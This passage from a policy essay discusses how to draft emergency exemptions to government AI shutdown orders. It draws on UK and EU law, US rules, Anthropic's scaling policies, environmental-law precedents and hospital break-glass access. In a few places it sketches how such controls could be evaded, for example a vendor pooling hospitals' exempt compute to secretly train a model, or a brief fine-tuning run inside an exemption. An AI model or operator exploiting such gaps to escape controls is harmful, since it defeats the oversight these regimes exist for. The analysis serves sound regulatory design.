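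The seven-day report to Parliament, with reasons and if possible a debate in each House, is stronger than its American equivalent, since the US Commerce Department never had to publish its reasons for suspending Fable 5 in June. The report is a check on the minister, but after seven days it comes too late for a hospital. The right to go to the High Court is also limited. It applies when officials close premises or turn off systems because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules, but the clause does not extend it to the original shutdown direction. Where the right applies, the court may vary the measures, so a judge could spare a hospital's systems without cancelling everything else.

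Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported NC12 alongside Sobel, but the Commons never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote on 16 June, all of which failed. The bill then passed its third reading without a division.

The idea returned in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, including the shutdown of data centres, as a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By early September ministers were exploring their own powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI-enabled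 cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the government's clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, require tests and sanction companies that refuse. The clause could cover a developer anywhere in the world if a British energy company used its model. This is an opinion piece by an opponent of the clause, and ministers can fairly answer that nobody can list next year's AI incidents in a statute. The consultation would also be a natural place for hospitals to ask for an exemption. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, so an MP who noticed that the regulations omitted hospitals could not simply add them.

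Smith also points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. An exemption lifts only the controls of the government that wrote it. Even a perfect British exemption would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order came from the US government.

### Approval before or after use

Several existing rules contain exemptions in the full sense. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has emergency exemptions in Articles 5 and 46. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 allows reviews of autonomous weapons to be waived. Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, lets federal agencies waive safeguards on their own AI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules of September 2023, also had an emergency clause.

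| Exemption | Trigger | Who decides | Timing of approval | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, urgent use | Urgent police need for one of three listed purposes | Judge or independent authority | Police must request it within 24 hours of starting | Stop at once and delete all data and results |
| Article 46, ordinary route | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health | National market surveillance authority | Before use | Wait for the normal assessment |
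| Article 46, urgent route | Exceptional reasons of public security, or an imminent threat to life or safety | The same authority | During or after use | Stop at once and discard all results |
| Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Before use | The normal reviews apply |
| M-25-21 | A safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The agency's own chief AI officer | Before use | The normal safeguards apply |
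| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Extreme emergency | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Before use | No procedure |

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar methods to identify people in public at a distance, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each country decides whether to allow any of these uses. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, but in an urgent case the police may start before they have approval.

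Article 46 covers high-risk AI systems, which must normally pass a conformity assessment before anyone puts them into service. The ordinary route lets a national authority admit a particular system for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The exemption removes a delay and leaves the standard in place, which is a good principle for any drafter. An AI regulator could likewise let a hospital proceed without waiting for a licence but still require it to keep logs.

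Only law enforcement and civil protection authorities can use the urgent route. A hospital has to use the slower, ordinary route, even when its patients may have only an hour, and Article 46 sets no deadline for the authority's answer.

A simple comparison can settle which order to use. Approval can come before use if:

time the regulator needs to decide < tolerable outage

The water company in the previous section can run its pumps by hand for five days, so a regulator that answers within two days can require prior approval. The same regulator would always answer too late for the sepsis alerts. Letting operators use the exemption first and seek approval afterwards avoids this delay. It also limits the damage from a false claim, because a dishonest operator can use the exemption only until the regulator decides. But if that is long enough to cause a catastrophe, as it may be with a model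 that can attack power grids, approval after use is unsafe however quickly the regulator works.

The regulator can avoid much of this dilemma by approving the function in calm conditions, months before any order. That leaves only the much smaller question of whether the emergency has arrived, which a duty officer can answer at night.

The EU's rule on refusals needs adapting before anyone copies it for healthcare. If a court rejects a facial-recognition search, deleting the results protects people the police should not have identified. If a regulator rejects a hospital's use of imaging triage, doctors may already be treating patients based on the results, and deleting the results would endanger those patients. The hospital should keep whatever belongs in the medical record and use the rest only for the review. It also needs time to get its fallback running, so "stop at once" should mean stopping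 as soon as staff can take over, by a deadline the regulator sets.

The drafter must also decide what happens if officials do not respond. Under the American bill, a company's petition is refused if the Secretary fails to answer it. Under Article 46, an authorisation through the ordinary route counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days. Each choice determines who bears the consequences of official delay. For a function that keeps patients alive, the regulator is better placed to bear them than the patients, who cannot wait, because it can employ staff overnight.

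### Waivers that organisations grant themselves

The last three exemptions in the table leave the decision inside the organisation that the rule restrains. A chief AI officer, for example, knows the agency's systems and can decide in an afternoon, without waiting for an outside regulator. But the person who decides also works for the organisation that the rule inconveniences.

A rule can limit this problem, even with the broadest trigger, by fixing in advance what can never be waived, as Directive 3000.09 does with legal review. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive their review in cases of "urgent military need", for which the directive sets no further test, but cannot waive the legal review.

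M-25-21 covers AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and provide human oversight, among other safeguards. The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a specific system, in writing and after a risk assessment, on either of two grounds. The first is that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall. Ambulances may pass red lights for the same reason, and an outsider can check the claim by comparing the risks with and without the safeguard. The second is that the safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground is harder to check, because almost any safeguard impedes something and the agency itself judges what is unacceptable. The memo partly makes up for this by requiring agencies to track their waivers,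 report them to the budget office and publish summaries with reasons, which discourages agencies from relying on weak ones.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company not to train or release more capable models until it had suitable safeguards. Under the policy's emergency clause, the company could substantially loosen these limits if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help prevent the catastrophe. The company would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

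In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this clause. Under the new one, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because it would then be adding little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A third version, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

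The argument for the 2024 change is reasonable, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may not make anyone safer. But a competitor with weaker safeguards is an ordinary condition of the industry, likely to last for years, rather than an emergency like a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. An exemption that depends on what competitors do can therefore become permanent without anyone announcing it, and the company that benefits also judges whether its competitors are careless.

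### Precise triggers and broad standards

A precise trigger specifies facts that someone can check, such as ten deaths or a failed generator, while a broad standard, such as "urgent military need", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ largely in timing. Lawmakers decide what a precise rule covers before anyone acts, while officials and courts decide what a standard covers afterwards, case by case. Precision is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, because lawmakers do the work once and everybody uses the result.

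This argument doesn't fit emergencies well. Some kinds, such as hospital software outages and storms that bring down power lines, are common enough to list, and a drafter with a good inventory can describe how each would affect a sepsis alert. But the worst emergencies are often the ones that nobody described. In Texas in 2021, the utilities' lists of critical customers were precise, but they left out most of the gas facilities that the power plants depended on. A numerical threshold has another weakness, which is that it may be met only after the harm has occurred, as with an exemption that opens only after ten deaths.

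Broad standards have the opposite problem of covering too much. They cover unforeseen emergencies, but also anything an operator can plausibly describe as one. After a few lenient decisions, later applicants can cite them, and the exemption widens without any change to its text. Broad standards also hurt honest users, because a cautious hospital may not dare to rely on "serious disruption" if a wrong guess means a heavy fine, while a bolder company will take the chance.

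We can compare the two by expected harm, as in the first section. Suppose a regulator receives 500 requests in a year, and 100 of them come from real emergencies. As before, a false refusal does 50 units of harm and a false grant does 20. The error counts are invented.

| Wording | Real emergencies missed | False requests let through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise list | 15 | 5 | 15 × 50 + 5 × 20 = 850 |
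| Broad standard | 2 | 60 | 2 × 50 + 60 × 20 = 1,300 |
| Precise list with a strict backstop | 5 | 13 | 5 × 50 + 13 × 20 = 510 |

With these numbers, the list beats the standard. The standard misses 13 fewer emergencies but lets through 55 more false requests, so it becomes the better choice only if a missed emergency does more than about 85 units of harm. Regulators will lean towards the standard if they think mostly about dying patients, and towards the list if they think mostly about dangerous models.

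The third row combines the two approaches. Operators whose emergency is on the list can act immediately. Anyone else has to use a backstop, a broader clause that requires a higher threshold of harm and a quick decision by an outsider. The combination works better here because the list covers most real emergencies, so the regulator has time to examine the few requests made under the broad clause. This seems the best arrangement for AI controls, provided that the backstop stays harder to use than the list. If it becomes easier, operators will stop registering their functions and the regulator will have only the broad standard to rely on.

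### Redrafting a vague clause

Here is the kind of sentence that might appear in a shutdown law after a late request from the health ministry:

*An operator may continue to use a suspended AI system where this is necessary to avoid serious disruption to critical services.*

It exempts the whole system, and the operator decides what is necessary, serious and critical. Nobody has to tell the regulator, and the permission has no end. A testable version needs a register, drawn up in advance from the operators' inventories. Each entry names a function, the account that performs it, its tolerable outage and its fallback. The clause could then read as follows:

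1. A shutdown order does not apply to a registered function while its fallback is unable to carry it.
2. The operator's duty manager records when the exempt use began and why the fallback could not cope, and notifies the regulator within one hour.
3. A registered operator may continue an unregistered function if stopping it would probably kill or seriously injure someone within 24 hours and no fallback exists. The regulator's duty officer must agree first. If the officer has not answered within 30 minutes, the operator may proceed until the officer decides.
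4. The regulator confirms or refuses each use within 24 hours of notice. After a refusal, the operator moves to the safest alternative by a deadline that the regulator sets. It keeps the results that patients' care requires and uses the rest only for the review.
5. No exemption permits the training of a model, or the use of a capability that the order identifies as dangerous.

(The register would also have to cap the computing power and the length of each use.)

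The hospital network's imaging triage shows how the first paragraph works. Its fallback is adequate only during the day, so the order applies until evening, when the exemption begins. The exemption ends automatically in the morning, and an inspector can check the times against the staff rota. Billing never qualifies, because the network did not register it and a late invoice will not cause a death.

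Suppose a flood cuts off half the region's roads, and the network's ambulance-routing software depends on the suspended model, but nobody had registered it. Under the third paragraph, the dispatcher gets an answer within half an hour, which is slow for an ambulance but much faster than seven days. The limit to registered operators matters here because the rule on silence would otherwise let impostors overwhelm the duty officer with calls and then proceed when no answer came.

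The words "probably" and "seriously injure" still require judgement, but a doctor can give evidence on both, which nobody could do for "serious disruption".

The fifth paragraph prevents an AI company from using a hospital's emergency to finish training its next model. It also creates the hardest case. If a government suspends a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, a power company under attack may want that same ability to find the hole before the attacker does. The clause forbids this, perhaps wrongly. A regulator could soften it by letting a short list of vetted defenders keep the capability, as the Commerce Department eventually did with Mythos 5. The regulator would have to choose them before the attack and accept that anyone who stole their credentials would gain the capability the order was meant to remove.

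## Limiting how long and how much

A hospital with a real emergency can still keep an exemption longer than it needs to, or use it for other work. Four limits guard against this.

| Limit | How it works | Abuse it stops | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The exemption ends at a set time unless someone approves it again | A permission that continues because nobody has the job of ending it | Officials can renew it out of habit |
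| Quantity cap | The holder may use only a fixed amount, such as a number of FLOP or hours | Ordinary work run under cover of a real emergency | Many small grants can add up to a large one |
| Cap on renewals | Officials may extend the exemption only a fixed number of times | Endless renewal | A real emergency may outlast the cap |
| Rising approval requirements | Each extension needs more votes, or a more senior or independent decision-maker | A definition of "emergency" that stretches a little further each time | The first grant is still easy to get |

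These four limits reduce what someone can gain from a false claim or impersonation, though none of them can detect either. A thief with a hospital's credentials would get three days of modest computing power instead of a year of unlimited use.

Regulators have used most of these limits for decades in environmental law, with mixed results.

### Methyl bromide, an exemption that shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting. Between 50 and 95% of it ends up in the atmosphere, where it damages the ozone layer, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005 and developing countries to do so by 2015.

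The treaty allows exemptions for "critical uses". A government that wants one must show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. American growers apply to EPA, the government nominates the uses it accepts, and the treaty's member countries decide. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says that a round takes up to three years, which is far too slow for a real emergency. But each exemption expires after a year and is capped in kilograms, and the procedure has a long record.

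The worldwide figures below come from the United Nations Environment Programme's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The American percentages are shares of the 25,528 tonnes the United States consumed in 1991. The last column shows American companies' remaining stocks of methyl bromide made before 2005, and comes from an archived version of EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

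| Year | Exempted worldwide (tonnes) | Authorised for the US (% of 1991 level) | Old US stocks at year end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,050 | 37 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | about 13,410 | 32 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 26 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 21 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 16.7 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 12.7 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 8.1 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 4.0 | 627 |
| 2013 | 611 | 2.2 | 357 |

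The worldwide total rose to 745 tonnes in 2015, when the phase-out reached developing countries and they began to need exemptions too. By 2020 it had fallen to 83 tonnes. According to UNEP, member countries approved only one use for 2025, which was 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants in Canada.

The yearly sunset was a major reason the exemptions shrank, because growers had to prove their case again each time while alternatives kept improving. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015), the American rule for 2016, records applications from tomato growers in Michigan and Florida, almond growers in California and an association of golf course superintendents. EPA found that each had a feasible alternative, and the government nominated only cured pork and Californian strawberries. The number of American sectors nominated fell from 17 for 2006 to one for 2017.

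EPA also subtracted unsold and stockpiled gas from the amount of new gas it allowed. Member countries had allowed the United States up to 234.8 tonnes of new gas for 2016. EPA took off 86.3 tonnes that companies had produced or imported for critical uses in 2014 but not sold, and 7.9 tonnes that it judged available from the old stocks, which left 140.5 tonnes. Companies also could not save an unused allowance for the following year.

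Outside review seems to have mattered less directly. Each year from 2005 to 2013, member countries authorised less than the United States had requested, but the gap never exceeded three percentage points. Most of the decline came from smaller requests. The prospect of review by foreign experts may have kept those requests down, though the figures cannot show whether it did.

The record has three weaknesses. First, American companies held 12,994 tonnes of old stock at the end of 2004, more than the roughly 9,400 tonnes authorised for the following year, and some growers could use that stock without a new exemption. UNEP therefore warns that falling exemptions do not prove that users switched to alternatives, and it suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stock remain worldwide. Second, the table leaves out the treaty's separate standing exemption for fumigating goods against quarantine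 pests and before export. Third, the critical-use exemption has no final date, and although it was meant to be temporary, it was still in use twenty years after the phase-out.

The treatment of unused allowances is the easiest part for an AI regulator to copy. Although computing power can't be stored, an operator can save up permission to use it. If a hospital uses half its allowance this week, the other half should therefore expire.

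### Pesticide emergencies that return every year

Section 18 of the US pesticide law is closer to an AI emergency exemption. It lets EPA permit a pesticide use without registration, the license that the agency grants after a safety review. EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* defines a qualifying emergency as an urgent, non-routine situation. State agriculture departments make most of the requests, usually to save a crop.

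The rules set a different time limit for each kind of emergency. A state facing a sudden outbreak can use a crisis exemption for 15 days. An exemption to prevent a large economic loss or protect public health lasts up to a year, and one against an invasive pest lasts up to three years. States can apply again for as long as the emergency continues. For the one-year exemptions, EPA may refuse a repeat application if the manufacturer has made no effort to register the use after three years, or five for some minor uses.

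That is a sensible renewal test, because it depends on whether anyone is working to make the exemption unnecessary. But EPA was poorly placed to apply it. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018) found that nobody had to collect information on progress towards registration. EPA also did not report whether exempted uses ever gained full approval.

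States and federal agencies submitted 1,104 applications between January 2010 and early September 2017, or about 140 a year. EPA staff told the auditors that the number had fallen over time and took this as a sign of success. The auditors disagreed, because an application can cover any area of land. EPA's public database omitted the acreage, so a reader could not tell whether farmers had sprayed a pesticide on 1,000 acres or a million. In 2014 EPA refused a single request that could have covered three million acres.

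EPA's only official performance measure was speed. It took 48 days on average in the 2016 fiscal year, against a target of 45 reported to Congress and an internal target of 50. The auditors recommended also measuring the effects on health and the environment. EPA replied that this was neither appropriate nor feasible, and five of the eight recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out. In March 2019 the acting inspector general accepted the agency's plans for corrective action (Sheehan, 2019, *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions*).

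The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, accuses the EPA in *EPA Watchdog* of abusing emergency approvals to let pesticides through. The audit does not settle this, because the auditors did not examine whether individual decisions were right. Some of the emergencies were certainly serious. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease with no known cure, had infected about 80% of Florida's citrus trees by one estimate and was costing growers $331 million a year. But a disease like that will not end within a year, and each renewal of an emergency approval makes it harder to call the situation non-routine.

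An AI regulator can avoid the same uncertainty by publishing the number of exemptions and the computing power used under each. It can also reverse the renewal test by refusing further extensions until the operator shows progress on a fallback. The hospital network, for example, might have to prove that it has advertised for a second night radiologist.

### The backup generators that gained 100 hours

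Backup generators mostly burn diesel, and for years their owners faced lighter pollution rules than owners of larger generators because they were supposed to run only when the normal supply failed. Randolph (2015), in *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the opinion of a federal appeals court, traces how EPA widened that exemption:

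- In 2004 EPA let generators run without emission controls for unlimited periods in emergencies and for testing, plus 50 hours a year for any other purpose.
- In 2008 it worried that owners would use the 50 hours to sell power at times of high demand, and banned them from earning money that way.
- In 2010 it added 15 hours a year for emergency demand response, in which customers take less power from the grid when a blackout threatens.
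- In 2013 it raised the 15 hours to 100.

The 2013 rule had a precise trigger, allowing owners to use the 100 hours only when the grid operator had declared a serious shortage or when voltage or frequency had dropped by at least 5%. But many owners also received payments for being available. Power companies and environmental groups told EPA that these payments would create a vicious circle. Generators without emission controls were cheap to run, so their owners could underbid ordinary power stations in the markets that pay for spare capacity. Investors would then build fewer power stations, shortages would become more common, and the diesel engines would run more often.

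The court struck down the 100 hours in May 2015 because EPA had failed to answer the argument. EPA had said that energy markets were outside its responsibilities, even though it had justified the rule by the needs of the grid. The court did not decide whether the prediction was right. Judge Randolph also faulted EPA for not explaining why the allowance had to apply nationwide when the main need was in rural areas. EPA had also relied on a requirement that resources be available for 60 hours a year, but the grid operator that set the requirement had explained that a group of engines could meet it together.

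Even after the ruling, the allowance was slow to end. EPA (2015) asked the court to wait until 1 May 2016 before putting the ruling into effect, to protect the grid and give owners time to install emission controls. The D.C. Circuit (2016) order that put it into effect left the rest of the 2013 rule in force.

Data centres now raise the same question. Texas can order large sites onto their backup generators only in an emergency, so this power gives owners little reason to want shortages. The state's voluntary scheme, which pays large users to cut demand, is riskier. If a data centre could earn that money by running diesel engines without emission controls, its owner would profit from a strained grid, as in 2013. State grid rules and federal air rules also need to define an emergency the same way, or an operator may have to break one set of rules to obey the other.

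An AI exemption could start a similar cycle. If exempt computing avoided the cost of monitoring, vendors would offer it more cheaply, hospitals would spend less on fallbacks, and the next suspension would produce more real emergencies. EPA's 2008 condition is a good remedy. Nobody should be able to sell what an exemption allows them to use.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

A regulator that approves every renewal by the same procedure will tend to repeat its last decision. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent this for governments' emergency powers after terrorist attacks. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, would let the executive act alone for a week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. After that the emergency would end unless legislators voted to continue it, by majorities that rise as follows:

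| Period | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than 50% |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

With a high final threshold, a fairly small minority can end the emergency. A government that expects to need opposition votes later has a reason to use its powers carefully now. Legislators who want to end the emergency can also support it at first and change sides later without looking weak.

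Ackerman compares this with simpler rules. Israeli law limits an emergency to a year but lets a simple majority renew it indefinitely, and Israel has been in an official state of emergency since it was founded. Poland allows 90 days and a single extension of 60. Ackerman thinks Poland's limit is too rigid because the legal emergency can end while the real one continues, which gives officials a reason to break the law. In the Roman Republic, a dictator could serve at most six months, with no renewal. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none exceeded the limit. But they were aristocrats in a system that rotated power every year, and a modern government would behave differently.

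A serious objection to Ackerman's proposal is that it controls how long emergency powers last much better than how large they are. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain that it leaves unclear which powers an emergency would give the executive and who would decide. The main power sometimes appears to be detention without the usual evidence, and sometimes an open-ended list of measures. If nobody has fixed the size of the power, an 80% vote can extend something that few legislators understood when they first approved it. Ackerman does set some limits, including rights for detainees, but the objection holds for everything outside detention. A rule that requires rising approval therefore also needs a quantity cap.

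Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's view of how politicians behave in a panic rules out his proposal for strict limits on emergency powers. If politicians cannot resist these powers in a panic, they have little apparent reason to adopt strict limits or keep to them. This is less of a problem for AI exemptions, since a legislature can write the limits in calm conditions and a regulator cannot repeal them during a crisis.

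Ackerman's rule that each renewal needs a larger parliamentary majority would not suit a hospital, whose patients should not depend on a vote every two months. A regulator can get much the same effect by having someone further from the original decision approve each renewal. The duty officer might approve the first, the head of the agency the second, and an independent panel the rest. Ackerman worries that a government that needs more votes each time has more reason to hide its mistakes. A hospital seeking its fifth renewal would have the same reason to hide an incident, so the panel should see the usage records directly.

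### How much computing one exemption allows

The hospital network that sorted its AI uses needed 200 accelerators for night-time scans and sepsis alerts. Suppose that each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that the network gets 40% of that speed in practice, which is its utilisation. An exemption of 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, then allows:

200 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

A regulator can judge whether an exemption uses a lot of compute by comparing it with the threshold for a very large training run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set this threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). One exemption uses about 1/4,800 of that amount.

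About 4,800 exemptions would therefore reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold together, though each looks harmless on its own. One network renewing its exemption every 72 hours would take nearly 40 years to reach it, while forty similar networks would take only a year. In a three-week suspension, each network would use seven 72-hour exemptions, so about 690 networks would reach the threshold between them.

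Most of those hospitals could not combine their computing power because they run separate systems, but their vendor might be able to. A company that served all 690 networks would have 138,000 exempt accelerators in its own data centres, while each hospital's records would show only a small, reasonable exemption. If the company secretly used half of them to train a model, it would reach the threshold in six weeks. Demand-response companies openly did something similar when they grouped backup generators into "virtual power plants". The cap must therefore count all sites and renewals together, and it should count them by vendor as well as by hospital.

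At 60% utilisation, the same accelerators would use 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, and only about 3,200 exemptions would be needed to reach the threshold. Faster chips would also increase the compute used, so a cap on the number of accelerators would become looser every time a hospital upgraded, while a cap in FLOP would stay the same. The FLOP cap could also be lower than 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, because 120 of the 200 accelerators work only at night. With twelve-hour nights, the network would need about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

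The model clause for a shutdown order, which so far had five paragraphs, could now continue:

6. Each exempt use ends after 72 hours unless the regulator renews it. If the operator applied by the 48th hour and has had no answer, the use may continue for one more day.
7. Each 72-hour period has a cap in FLOP, based on the register. Unused computing power expires, and the operator may not sell it.
8. The duty officer may approve the first renewal, the head of the agency the second, and an independent panel up to four more. From the second renewal, the operator must show progress on a fallback.
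9. The regulator adds up the computing power used by all operators, including renewals, and publishes the total. It may not exceed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, or a lower limit for any one vendor, unless the panel raises the limit and gives reasons.

Six renewals bring the exemption to 21 days, the length of control that the network planned for. The regulator should decide before then whether the function deserves an ordinary licence, so that the exemption doesn't stop suddenly without a decision on the merits. This would avoid the gap that Ackerman saw in Poland's rule.

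The yearly limit in the ninth paragraph is half the threshold, enough for about 340 networks during a three-week suspension. A large country might need more, and the panel would then have to raise the limit quickly. It could work out in advance how much to allow from the number of hospitals on the register. If the limit were too low, the hospitals that applied last would be wrongly refused.

### Harm that needs very little computing

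A FLOP cap is effective at preventing someone from training a large new model under an exemption, but it does little about a dangerous model that already exists, because the developer did the compute-heavy training before the emergency began.

Fine-tuning shows how large the gap is. To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller set of examples, which can give it a new skill or remove its safeguards. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a set of 100 million tokens, this gives:

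6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning run in this example would use 0.2% of the compute allowed under one exemption, and the network's 200 accelerators could finish it in about nine minutes. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 700,000 times the compute in this example, and at least $10 million in cost. A cap low enough to prevent such a run would also stop the hospital from monitoring its patients.

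Using a model requires even less compute. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so one exemption would let the same model generate roughly 150 billion tokens. An attack program of 5,000 tokens would use about one thirty-millionth of the allowance.

Pistillo and colleagues support thresholds based on training compute, but they say that these do not track every risk and that better algorithms can reduce the compute a capable model needs. They recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. An exemption's cap can work the same way. If a sepsis system suddenly uses three times its normal amount of compute, the regulator has a reason to investigate, although nine minutes of fine-tuning would hardly show up in three days of records.

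The exemption therefore also has to limit what the operator can do with the model. The fifth paragraph of the model clause already bans training and should say explicitly that this includes fine-tuning. Chips or cloud software might enforce part of that ban. The hospital can help by restricting what the system can return. Sepsis alerts need only a risk score for each patient, and imaging triage needs only an order for reading the scans. An account limited to these outputs would be of little use to someone who wants attack code, however much of the allowance is left.

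## How emergency access works in hospitals

Hospitals have let staff override access rules for decades, and researchers have studied the logs. The practice is called break-glass access, after the glass around a fire alarm (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018, *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*). Anyone may break the glass in an emergency, but others can see afterward that it was broken.

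When in doubt, patient record systems allow access, while dangerous systems such as railway signals and nuclear controls usually deny it, according to Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to electronic records. A doctor who cannot see an allergy may kill the patient, which is worse than the invasion of privacy when a doctor sees too much.

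### Opening a blocked record

Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department at three in the morning. The doctor needs his psychiatric record to find out what drugs he takes, but the hospital normally shows it only to psychiatric staff. A break-glass system works like this:

1. **Block.** The system checks the doctor's role and department, and refuses.
2. **Warning.** It tells her that she has no permission, that she can open the record anyway, and that it will record what she does.
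3. **Reason.** She picks a reason from a list or types one. The screen stays frozen until she does so or gives up.
4. **Temporary access.** The record opens for a limited time.
5. **Alert.** The system notifies her superior.
6. **Log entry.** It stores her name, the record, the time and her reason.
7. **Review.** Somebody decides afterwards whether she was justified.

*How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes a design for Hospital S. João in Porto that includes most of these steps. More than 500 doctors used the hospital's record system every day. They could read any patient's records, except for sensitive information such as HIV results, which only appointed doctors could see. The design aimed to combine "maximum freedom" of access with "maximum responsibility" for any exceptional use. Under the hospital's older form of override,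 staff could enter the paper records room and read anything, and the hospital could discipline them only if somebody happened to notice.

Hystad lists a time limit among the usual safeguards on emergency access. Two others are making users re-enter their password and opening only part of the record, so that they have to repeat the override to see more.

The alert is hard to build because the system needs an up-to-date record of each person's superior, and hospital staff change departments often. Ferreira and colleagues published the design before the tools for managing notifications were finished and before the hospital had fully introduced the policy, but they already worried that managers would receive too many alerts to read.

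### What American law requires

In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have a procedure for obtaining the electronic patient information they need in an emergency. This is one of the rule's mandatory items, so a hospital can't decide it doesn't need one. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record and examine activity in the system.

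The rule does not specify what form the procedure must take. Break-glass access is one way to comply, and a printed copy of key records for use in a power cut might be part of another. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both two-doctor practices and hospital groups, but it also allows procedures with no alert or time limit. An AI regulator that copied the wording would get a procedure from every operator but would have little assurance that any of these procedures was safe.

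### The idea behind break-glass access

The computer scientist Dean Povey developed a theory of this approach in 1999 and called it "optimistic security". Ordinary access control is pessimistic because it tries to prevent every forbidden action in advance. Povey proposed assuming that most requests are legitimate, letting users exceed their normal privileges, and dealing with the few cases of misuse afterwards. This makes sense when refusing access is worse than having to recover from misuse.

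Povey set conditions for letting users exceed their privileges. They can do so only through defined entry points, the system must be able to trace each action to a person, and an administrator must be able to examine it later. The organisation must be able to punish misuse, which deters it, and to undo it, for example by restoring a file that someone changed without good reason. AI controls will often fail to meet this last condition, recoverability.

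Ten years later, Achim Brucker and Helmut Petritsch dealt with a practical problem. Hospitals had usually bolted break-glass access onto their systems as a single switch, outside the normal rules. Brucker and Petritsch built it into the rules by giving permissions override levels and attaching obligations, which are things that the system or user must do in return for access. With the levels simplified to a single ladder, let P₀ be the set of requests that the system allows normally, P₁ the set it allows after a minor override and P₂ the set it allows in a full emergency. Then:

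P₀ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₂

Each level of access includes everything the levels below it allow, plus additional access. The system finds the lowest level that allows the request, prompts the user to accept that level's obligations, and grants only that level. A doctor who needs last week's blood test from another ward therefore does not have to declare a full emergency.

Norwegian hospitals have tiered access of this kind. The table follows the definitions in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office. DIPS, a supplier of record systems, calls the two overrides "green-light" and "blue-light".

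| Level | What it opens | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal access | Records of patients in active treatment, as far as the user's role and department require | None beyond logging |
| Green-light access | The same for patients who have left, have not yet arrived or are in another department | State a reason |
| Blue-light access | Records of all patients, across physical, psychiatric and addiction care | State a reason |

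According to Hystad, Norway's code of conduct for the health sector adds a heavier obligation at the top level, requiring hospitals to follow up every blue-light access as a deviation from the rules.

### How often Norwegian staff overrode the rules

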